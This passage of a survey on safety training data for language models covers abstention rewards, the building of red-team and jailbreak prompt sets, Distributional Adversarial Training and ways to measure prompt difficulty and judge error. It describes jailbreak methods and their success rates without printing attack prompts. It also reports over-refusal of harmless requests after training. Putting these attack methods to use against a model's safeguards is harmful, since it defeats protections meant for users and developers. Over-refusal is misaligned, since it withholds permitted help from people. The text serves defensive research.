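| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Two of the three models abstained less after training on the event data, although 40% of it favoured abstention. Teaching a model facts about 2034 may well make it more likely to answer other questions about 2034. General preference data offset the drop in abstention in Llama but hardly did so in Olmo. A share of abstention pairs that works for one model can therefore be too small for another, even when both learn the same facts.

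### What a reward for abstaining does

Reinforcement learning lets the developer set the reward for abstaining directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, p, is above (1+r)/2. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an added "I don't know" option.

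| Reward r | Confidence at which answering pays | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% | 15 / 6 / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% | 0 / 0 / 100% |

The break-even points explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gives a model no reason ever to abstain, and neither model did. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10.3%, from 32.5% before training and without the option to abstain. Its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones. The average reward still rose from 0.35 to 0.50, because the answers Qwen gave up mostly had about an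 even chance of being right, and at this reward answering beats abstaining only when that chance is above 65%.

This reward can also explain why Granite came to always abstain. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right. If it can't tell which of its answers are correct, answering everything earns about −0.06 on average, while abstaining earns 0.3. The developer therefore has to consider the model's accuracy when setting the reward. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. But the fall in Qwen's errors and the collapse of Granite are much too large to be noise.

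On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward had no effect on abstention. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases. Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against others on the same prompt. If the abstentions were spread evenly, about one group of eight rollouts in 400 would contain one, and training can't reinforce a response that almost never occurs. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

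Terven and colleagues explain why a heavier penalty can't solve this problem. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt give answers, two right and six wrong. In their scheme, a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers all eight scores by the same amount, which cancels out when the method subtracts the other rollouts' average score from each one. The penalty only matters on prompts where some rollouts answer and others abstain.

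Models can be taught to abstain by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell to 26%, about half the original rate, but its correct answers also fell, from 49.6% to 35%. Replacing the answers to questions the model had got wrong, instead of a random selection, surprisingly gave a worse result, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that the proportion of abstentions caused this, because about 60% of responses were abstentions after that fine-tuning. If so, the proportion mattered more than which questions were chosen for abstention.

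Training the answering model may not be the best approach. Terven and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty reward on Qwen3-14B, and none was consistently better than the others. They got a clearer improvement by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. On trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's confidence, and the error rate among those shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, even the selector scored slightly worse than never answering.

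### Knowability or the future tense?

Questions about events after the training cutoff often contain the word "will", and questions about earlier events seldom do, so a model could score well on a dated test set by declining anything in the future tense. That model would refuse to say what day of the week Christmas falls on next year, and it would still invent the winner of an election held last month.

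In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested for this shortcut. The study deals mainly with outcomes that nobody can know in advance, such as whether a share price will rise over the next ten trading days. Twelve leading models gave a prediction in 6.5% of such cases when they saw only the question, but in 54.0% when it came with a panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, panels of made-up numbers raised the rate about as much as real ones.

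To correct this, Aggarwal fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases came with an impressive but useless panel of data. Each of these had a counterpart in which the panel settled the question, so the model couldn't just decline whenever it saw a panel.

The test for the shortcut used 240 new questions covering every combination of tense and knowability. An answerable question about the future might be whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. An unknowable question about the present might be whether a die that someone has just rolled and covered shows a six.

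| | Present tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 72 questions, 2 declined | 48 questions, none declined |
| Unknowable | 54 questions, all declined | 66 questions, all declined |

The trained model answered the 48 answerable questions about the future and declined the 54 unknowable ones about the present, as did a separately trained copy. A model that followed tense would have done the reverse. This rules out the tense rule quite convincingly, but not every shortcut, because the unknowable questions often contained words like "fair", "hidden" or "covered", which the model may have used as cues. The model declined all 54 unknowable questions about the present, but only 15 of them were truly unpredictable. The other 39 depended on a fact that was settled but out of sight.

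The learned behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's format. When the required format didn't allow reasoning before the decision, the trained models declined only 20% to 28% of the unknowable questions about the present. An earlier version had failed when the prompt both offered a search tool and showed a useless panel, a combination found in 9.0% of its training examples. Aggarwal raised the share to 25.5% and made the panels more realistic, after which the model declined reliably under most prompts. Because Aggarwal made both changes at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the larger share, but it suggests checking how often each combination of features occurs in a training set, as well as each feature on its own.

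### The right response depends on the model

Prompts that teach a model to abstain need to be accompanied by similar prompts that it should answer, just as harmful prompts need borderline ones. For questions about events after the training cutoff, these similar prompts are dated questions about earlier events.

The correct label for an abstention prompt, however, depends on the model. Any model should refuse to help with a burglary, but only some should answer a question about an election in March. A model whose training text runs to June should answer it, while one whose text stops in January should say "I don't know." Developers can therefore reuse a set of harmful prompts for their next model, but have to relabel a set of abstention prompts whenever the cutoff moves or the model gains a search tool.

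A model's failure rate also helps determine the right response to a factual question, whereas for a harmful request it only affects how much weight the prompt should get. A model should refuse a harmful request even if it complies in 90% of its rollouts, but it should abstain from a factual question because it answers wrongly in 90% of them. If it answers correctly half the time, the question has no correct label until the developer chooses a threshold like the t in the penalty formula.

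How often a model abstains is a poor measure of whether training has worked. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability of refusing a question and the probability of answering it incorrectly, so 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. They estimate it by letting a model refuse and then making it answer the questions it refused. Telling models to be more cautious greatly changed how often they refused but barely changed the index. More accurate models weren't reliably better at choosing what to refuse, since accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the index.

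Because "cannot" and "should not" refusals sound so similar, removing a model's safety training might make it hallucinate more. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tested this on six models in April 2026 and found that the effect depends on how the training is removed. One method fine-tunes the model on data that includes some harmful examples. The other edits the weights so the model can no longer use the internal direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal.

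| Average change in hallucination rate | Fine-tuning | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| TofuEval (summaries of long dialogues) | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

Both methods made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, but only fine-tuning made their summaries much less faithful. The damage probably comes from the fine-tuning itself, which also hurt the models' general abilities, rather than from the loss of refusals. Neither benchmark includes questions about events after the training cutoff or gives credit for declining to answer, so the experiment doesn't show how either method affects "I don't know" answers. The results suggest that truthfulness doesn't depend much on the mechanism for refusing harmful requests, so a developer who wants both truthfulness and refusals will probably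 need prompts for each.

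## How are sets of harmful and adversarial prompts built?

Developers get harmful prompts for safety training mainly from people they hire to attack a model, from logs of real conversations and from other language models. Each source provides many prompts for some topics, wordings and languages and very few for others.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who created them. Very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and models. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of model-written prompts, most often from a version of GPT-3.5. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets took some or all of their prompts from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. An old dataset's gaps can therefore carry over into many newer ones.

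### People hired to attack

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who produced 38,961 attacks. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. A prolific worker's habits therefore count, on average, more than twenty times as much as another worker's. The workers also weren't typical of the population. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25.

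Anthropic let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. When reviewers later rated 1,000 of the attacks, they often disagreed about which had succeeded. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits Helpful and Harmless, another dataset for which crowdworkers attacked a model without clear guidelines. The audit sorted the attacks into ten topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, pranks, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and "irrelevant". The last group includes a question about whether time only flows forward. No topic is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which ordinary people probably don't think of when asked to make a chatbot say something bad.

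A developer can control coverage by giving red-teamers more specific tasks. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red-teamers followed computer-generated instructions with up to five randomly chosen parameters, such as the rule to make the model break and the demographic group to target. They produced 8,360 dialogues, averaging about 16 turns. The random draw determines how often each combination comes up, rather than the enthusiasm of a few workers. However, the draw can only cover the rules and groups that the designers listed.

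### Conversations with real users

Chatbot logs contain the requests people make when nobody has told them to attack the model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is a collection of a million chatbot conversations. An automatic filter flagged about 5% of them as unsafe and may have missed many more. English accounts for 78% of the turns in that collection and 53% in *WildChat* (2024), a similar one.

Neither dataset comes from a random sample of users. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) notes that contributors to *WildChat* got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers log their conversations. People with something to hide may well have declined.

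Real users' attacks seem to be more elaborate than crowdworkers'. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers took flagged prompts from both collections and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They then had GPT-4 list each prompt's tactics, or the ways the user had disguised the request. It found an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Helpful and Harmless. Some of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers discarded unsuccessful prompts from users but not from crowdworkers. The users' tactics fell into 5,688 distinct clusters.

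### Model-written prompts and the four cells

The same researchers used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, an open training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains four kinds of prompt:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Adversarial | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, and the harmless ones either resemble harmful requests in their wording or discuss sensitive topics innocently. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote plain prompts into adversarial ones using two to seven randomly drawn tactics. Two filters removed rewrites of harmful prompts if they had drifted off topic or no longer posed a risk. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, and each adversarial harmful prompt got the same refusal as its plain original.

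WildJailbreak combines users' tactics with subjects chosen by a model. Because the tactics are drawn at random, users may never have tried many of the combinations. The set also reflects one view of harm. For example, it counts a request to diagnose a possible psychotic disorder as harmful, although some developers would want their model to answer carefully. About half of the prompts are harmful, ten times the flagged share in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, so the set's proportions don't represent ordinary use.

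To find out what each cell contributes, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. They tested the models on plain harmful requests from the common benchmark HarmBench, plain harmless requests from XSTest, and adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak's held-out data.

| Cells used in training | Attack success, plain | Attack success, adversarial | Harmless requests refused, plain | Harmless requests refused, adversarial |
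|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

Training on plain harmful prompts did little to protect the model against adversarial ones. Training on adversarial prompts gave more protection against plain ones, but a fifth of the plain prompts still succeeded. Without harmless prompts in the safety data, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked adversarial. Its refusal rate for plain harmless requests hardly changed, probably because the general instructions already included plenty of them.

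The adversarial results overstate the model's robustness, since the same procedure produced both the training and the test prompts. On jailbreak templates that people had written independently, training on all four cells lowered the attack success rate from 66.0% to 14.0%. That is a large improvement, but 14.0% is still well above the 1.7% in the table.

Training on prompts from a single attack method can prepare a model poorly for other attacks. *CHASE* (2026) reports a controlled comparison that varied only the source of the adversarial prompts. Prompts from one automated rewriting method reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, while prompts from an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning reduced it by 43.2%. The first set worked well against the method that produced it, but much less well against the methods that differed most from it. Mixing sources can guard against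 this. The training data for *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that flags harmful prompts and responses, combines prompts from models, real users and crowdworkers.

### Prompts in other languages

Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 were only in English. Safety training in English carries over poorly to languages with little training text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies on the subject. In one of them, from 2023, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages.

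Translating the training set doesn't always make a model safer in other languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) describes training a model on translated versions of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. This made the model safer in widely used languages but had little or no effect in less widely used ones. The model may have known those languages too poorly to learn much from the data.

Translation also carries over one culture's idea of harm. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. A question about suicide methods is a global harm, while a Filipino question that assumes the Badjao shouldn't get an education is a local one, because recognising the harm requires knowing that they are an indigenous group whom the country's education system has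 left out. The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The English share was 42%, so a set translated from English would contain many harms specific to English-speaking countries and miss those specific to places where people speak the other languages.

Training on one kind of harm can still help with the other. Aakanksha and colleagues used a language model to expand a sample of the prompts, then trained on the result. Training on local harms alone reduced harmful responses to global prompts by 77.8%, 11.6 percentage points more than training on global harms did. The test prompts came from the same collection as the sample, so this may overstate how well the training would work on prompts written by other people.

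### Sampling from a distribution of harmful text

All these methods produce a finite list of prompts. In adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, researchers call the average loss over such a list the empirical risk and the average over all language the population risk:

$$R_{emp} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{rob}(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad R_{pop} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\ell_{rob}(x,y;\theta)\right]$$

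Here q is the distribution of natural language, treated as pairs of a prompt x and a response y. The robust loss ℓ_rob is the loss on a pair after an attacker alters the prompt in the most damaging way available. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which tries to narrow the gap between the two risks by sampling new prompts from a model of q.

They first restrict q to pairs with a harmful response. If h(y) = 1 means that the response y is harmful, the restricted distribution is

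$$\tilde q(x,y) = q(x,y \mid h(y)=1) = q(y \mid h(y)=1)\; q(x \mid y)$$

The right-hand side describes sampling a harmful response first, and then a prompt that would be likely to come before it. The prompt doesn't have to preserve the wording or even the apparent meaning of any original request, because only the response it leads to matters.

Ordinary language models are badly suited to the second stage because they generate responses from prompts and can't directly do the reverse. A diffusion language model learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it models prompt and response jointly and can fill in a prompt from the response alone.

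Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if a harmful response is likely to follow it in natural text. Such a prompt should work on many models because they train on much of the same text. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model, and a harmful response is unlikely to follow it in natural text. Machine-optimised strings of characters are a typical example. When the researchers tried attacks made for Llama 3 8B on five other models, the prompts generated by the diffusion model succeeded far more often than optimised strings or random distortions of the text. They were also more varied.

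The harmful responses in the experiments came from 100 training behaviours in HarmBench, each a specific harmful thing to get a model to do. The diffusion model LLaDA generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour. The researchers ran these prompts on the model they were about to train, had a judge score the responses and kept the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, for a total of 1,600.

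Training then altered each prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens) to make the harmful response as likely as possible, and taught the model to refuse anyway. A separate loss term kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

### What the sampled prompts achieved

The tests used 100 behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. In the table, "embedding changes only" means the same kind of training but on a fixed set of prompts, and "sampled prompts only" means training on the diffusion model's prompts without changing their embeddings. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

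| | Optimised strings | Rewriting by a model | Random distortions | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding changes only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
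| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B**, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Embedding changes only | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT did much better than its rivals when a defence was counted as failing on a behaviour if any attack succeeded. By that measure, the next best method, which mixes embedding changes with optimised strings, failed on 77% of behaviours on Llama and 75% on Qwen. But nearly all of DAT's gain over embedding changes alone on Llama came on diffusion-written prompts, the kind it trains on. On Qwen, DAT also did better against rewriting and random distortions. Hu and colleagues motivate the method with requests in the past tense or in translation, but didn't test it on either.

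This protection came with over-refusal. After DAT, both models refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Llama refused just as many after training with embedding changes alone, so the sampled prompts don't seem to be the main cause. Qwen's refusal rate was eight points higher with DAT than with embedding changes alone. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed little, from 63.8% to 63.9% for Llama and from 78.9% to 77.3% for Qwen.

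In October 2026, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski retested the released DAT models on the same 100 behaviours and got considerably worse results (*Adversarial Self-Distillation*).

| DAT models | Rewriting by a model | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original test | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| Llama, new test | 38% | 15% | 47% |
| Qwen, original test | 0% | 14% | 18% |
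| Qwen, new test | 35% | 11% | 44% |

The researchers were promoting a rival method, but they also found DAT stronger against diffusion-written prompts than its inventors had. The difference lies in the rewriting attack, whose success depends on how testers implement it and how many attempts they allow. This result fits poorly with the theory behind DAT, because fluent rewordings are arguably closer to natural language than optimised strings are, so a model trained on a good sample of natural harmful prompts should handle them well.

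In the new test, 99.66% of the Qwen version's 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests were the same sentence. The model also refused 19 of 25 harmless requests for definitions, all of which the original model had answered. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model stopped refusing directly and mostly produced broken text or, less often, complied. Varied prompts evidently don't make up for a set of training responses with little variety.

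### Does the theory explain the results?

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem. Let R_diff be the average robust loss when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{pop} - R_{diff}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average total variation distance between the natural prompts for a harmful response and the diffusion model's prompts for it. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

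Two averages between −M and M can't differ by more than 2M, so the theorem is only informative if ε is well below 1. The researchers didn't measure ε, and small differences at each token can add up to a large distance over a whole prompt. For example, if the two distributions have a Bhattacharyya coefficient (a measure of overlap) of 0.98 at each token, independently of the other tokens, then over 64 tokens the coefficient falls to 0.98⁶⁴, or about 0.27, and ε is at least 0.72. The evidence on fidelity is indirect. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025), diffusion models with more pretraining produced more effective prompts, while instruction tuning removed most of this ability.

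The theorem also covers less than its statement suggests, because Hu and colleagues define the population risk over all language but their proof uses only the average over harmful responses. The narrower version makes more sense, since DAT's loss favours refusal on every pair it covers, and a model that minimised it over all language would refuse everything. But a bound on harmful responses doesn't limit over-refusal, which depends on the pairs the proof leaves out.

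The experiment uses 16 prompts for each of HarmBench's 100 behaviours, so the benchmark's choice of behaviours effectively sets the weight of each topic. Even the harmful responses are therefore not a natural sample of the restricted distribution, in which common kinds of harmful text, such as insults, would presumably far outnumber weapon instructions.

Raising the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion-written attacks on Llama from 54% to 22%. The researchers present this as evidence for the theorem, but the theorem doesn't include the number of samples. A larger sample gives a better estimate of R_diff, however far R_diff is from R_pop.

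Selecting the most effective prompts moves the training set further from natural language. Of every 1,000 candidates, the 16 that work best on the target model get a weight of 62.5 (1000/16), and the rest get zero. The resulting distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original, so even with a perfect diffusion model, the theorem would allow a gap of 1.97M out of a possible 2M. The selection also favours prompts that exploit weaknesses of the particular model, which the focus on data-specific prompts was meant to avoid.

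Yet the selection of prompts seems to matter a great deal. With over-refusal held equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts must be faithful to natural harmful text. But they didn't train a model on 16 random candidates, which would represent the diffusion model's distribution better than either extreme. Their comparison supports choosing prompts on which the model fails, whether or not they are natural.

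## What makes a prompt difficult, and how is difficulty measured?

Developers can measure how difficult a prompt is for a model by counting harmful responses, averaging a judge's rewards, comparing a response with good and bad examples, or calculating the training loss. These measures can rank the same prompts quite differently, and a measure's errors carry over into any weights based on it.

### Four measures

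The harmful rate is the most direct measure. The developer samples K rollouts for a prompt x, and a judge labels each one:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ is harmful}\,]$$

Here y_i is a rollout, and the term in the sum is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not. The hat marks an estimate of h(x), the true probability that the model's next response is harmful.

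In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) scored 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They sampled 64 rollouts per prompt and used the majority vote of three judge models to decide whether each was harmful. Llama never responded harmfully to 2,607 of the prompts and always responded harmfully to five. They kept the other 2,388 for training because these prompts had both harmful rollouts to correct and safe ones to use as the target.

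In reinforcement learning, the developer has a reward r for each rollout, often between 0 and 1. Difficulty is then one minus the mean reward:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r(x, y_i)$$

A prompt's difficulty can be measured as one minus the average reward of the model's responses to it. If a safe response earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, this equals the rate of harmful responses. A finer-grained reward can also count other failures, such as blunt refusals. Suppose an ideal answer earns 1, a blunt refusal 0.5 and a harmful answer 0. A prompt that always gets a blunt refusal then has a difficulty of 0.5, and so does one that gets an ideal answer half the time and a harmful answer the other half, although the first prompt's harmful rate is 0% and the second's is 50%. With a suitable reward, this measure also works for borderline prompts, where the failure is a refusal.

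The preference alignment margin is designed for DPO data, in which each prompt x comes with a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe one y⁻. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had an unaligned model write its own response ŷ. A small encoder model then turned each of the three texts into a single embedding e that represents its meaning. The margin is

$$m(x) = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y^+)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y^-)\big)$$

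where the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar embeddings. If the model's response has a similarity of 0.5 to the safe response and 0.8 to the unsafe one, the margin is −0.3 and the prompt counts as hard. Kumar and colleagues used the margin to order their training data from easy to hard.

The margin requires only one rollout and no judge, but it measures how closely a response resembles two examples rather than how harmful it is. A good refusal may not resemble either example much. The encoder cut each text off after 256 tokens, although the model could write up to 512, so it would miss any harm that appeared only after the cutoff. If a model responds well to a prompt half the time, a single rollout can put that prompt at either end of the ranking.

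The training loss on the desired response, which is the sum of −log P(token | preceding tokens), measures how unlikely the model is to produce that response. The developer can calculate it without sampling any responses. However, a model that reliably refuses can still have a high loss on a refusal worded differently from its own. The sum also grows with length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a refusal of 10 tokens has a loss of 6.9 and one of 100 tokens has a loss of 69. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this.

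The DPO loss contains no information about difficulty before training starts. At that point the model and the reference model are usually identical, so s(y) is zero for every response and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Pairs begin to have different losses only as the model moves away from the reference.

### A property of the prompt and the model together

A prompt's difficulty depends on the model that receives it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often several models gave harmful responses to the same requests. For "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", the rate was about one in a million for Phi-4 and one in 5,000 for Qwen2.5-7B.

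The wording matters at least as much. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. When the same question was reworded as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the rate rose to 19% for Phi-4 and 45% for Qwen. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, but paraphrases of other requests also shifted the rate by several orders of magnitude. Testing one wording therefore gives a developer little information about the others.

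The starting model also determines which measure is informative. Kumar and colleagues used models with the refusal mechanism removed. These models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks, so many prompts would probably have had harmful rates close to 100%. The margin can still rank such prompts. Gupta and colleagues had the opposite problem, because more than half of their prompts had a harmful rate of zero.

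Difficulty scores also go out of date as training changes the model, so a developer who measures difficulty only at the start of training will keep weighting prompts by the original model's failures.

### How far off a harmful rate can be

If the true harmful rate is h, the chance of seeing no harmful response in K independent rollouts is (1 − h)^K. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(h(1 − h)/K). For 64 rollouts, this gives:

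| True harmful rate | Chance of no harmful rollout | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 53% | 1.2 points |
| 5% | 4% | 2.7 points |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.75 points |
| 50% | almost 0% | 6.25 points |

A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% therefore shows no failures slightly more than half the time. The developer needs 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

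Many of the prompts that Gupta and colleagues kept are in this uncertain range. In the easier half of their pool, 39% of prompts produced exactly one failure in 64 rollouts. Some of the 2,607 prompts they discarded as safe probably had similar true failure rates and were discarded only by chance.

Splitting the prompts into a harder and an easier half is more reliable, but can still put some prompts in the wrong half. The cutoff was about 9.4%, or six harmful rollouts out of 64. A prompt with a true rate of 5% has a 10% chance of producing six or more, and one with a true rate of 15% has a 7% chance of producing fewer than six.

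Choosing the prompts with the highest measured rates also favours those that happened to score too high. A statistical model can correct for this. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the true rate as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After k harmful responses in n attempts, the updated average is

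$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Suppose harmful rates average 10% across all prompts, with α = 1 and β = 9. If a prompt has four rollouts and all are harmful, the raw estimate is 100% but the corrected one is 36%. If it has 64 rollouts and all are harmful, the corrected estimate is 88%. A developer who runs only a few rollouts per prompt should therefore be wary of giving extreme weights to the prompts that appear worst.

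For very rare failures, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations along the refusal direction, the one that Arditi and colleagues identified. They then sample k responses from this version and correct for the difference:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{target}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{unsafe}(y_i \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ is harmful}\,]$$

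If a harmful response is 10,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method needs access to the model's parameters. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, its estimates roughly matched those from 10,000 ordinary rollouts, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Ten thousand rollouts are too few to check much smaller estimates, such as the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4, but direct sampling did confirm that the most harmful paraphrases produced harmful responses sooner.

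### Errors by the judge

More rollouts reduce sampling error but don't correct a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a prompt that never gets a harmful response still has a 47% chance of at least one flag in 64 rollouts. The prompt would then enter the training pool as a mild failure.

If three judges each wrongly flag 1% of responses and err independently, a majority vote would wrongly flag only about 0.03%, which reduces the 47% to 2%. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to plain and adversarial prompts. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

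The HarmBench judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's, in a sample split equally between harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. These figures understate the judge's accuracy on ordinary rollouts because, before any human labelling, the researchers had used another judge to discard every response it considered safe. That removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of a safety-trained model's rollouts. But the study shows that a judge's "harmful" label can be nearly worthless in doubtful cases, and these cases determine whether a rarely failing prompt has a measured failure rate of zero or 3%.

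False flags matter most when researchers sample many rollouts per prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any one is flagged. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model responded once to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response, but 74.0% produced at least one in 10,000 rollouts. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag 63% of prompts over 10,000 rollouts even if every response were safe, so judge error might account for a good part of the increase. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct.

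Judges can err in either direction. Kumar and colleagues had two people label 200 responses without seeing the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 93% of the responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had missed a harmful response. But *SARSteer* (2025) reports 43 false alarms and only three misses in a check of 500 responses from models that process audio. The judge had flagged safe responses because of their topic. A developer can't correct for judge error without a human check on the same kind of responses.

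### When hard means mislabelled

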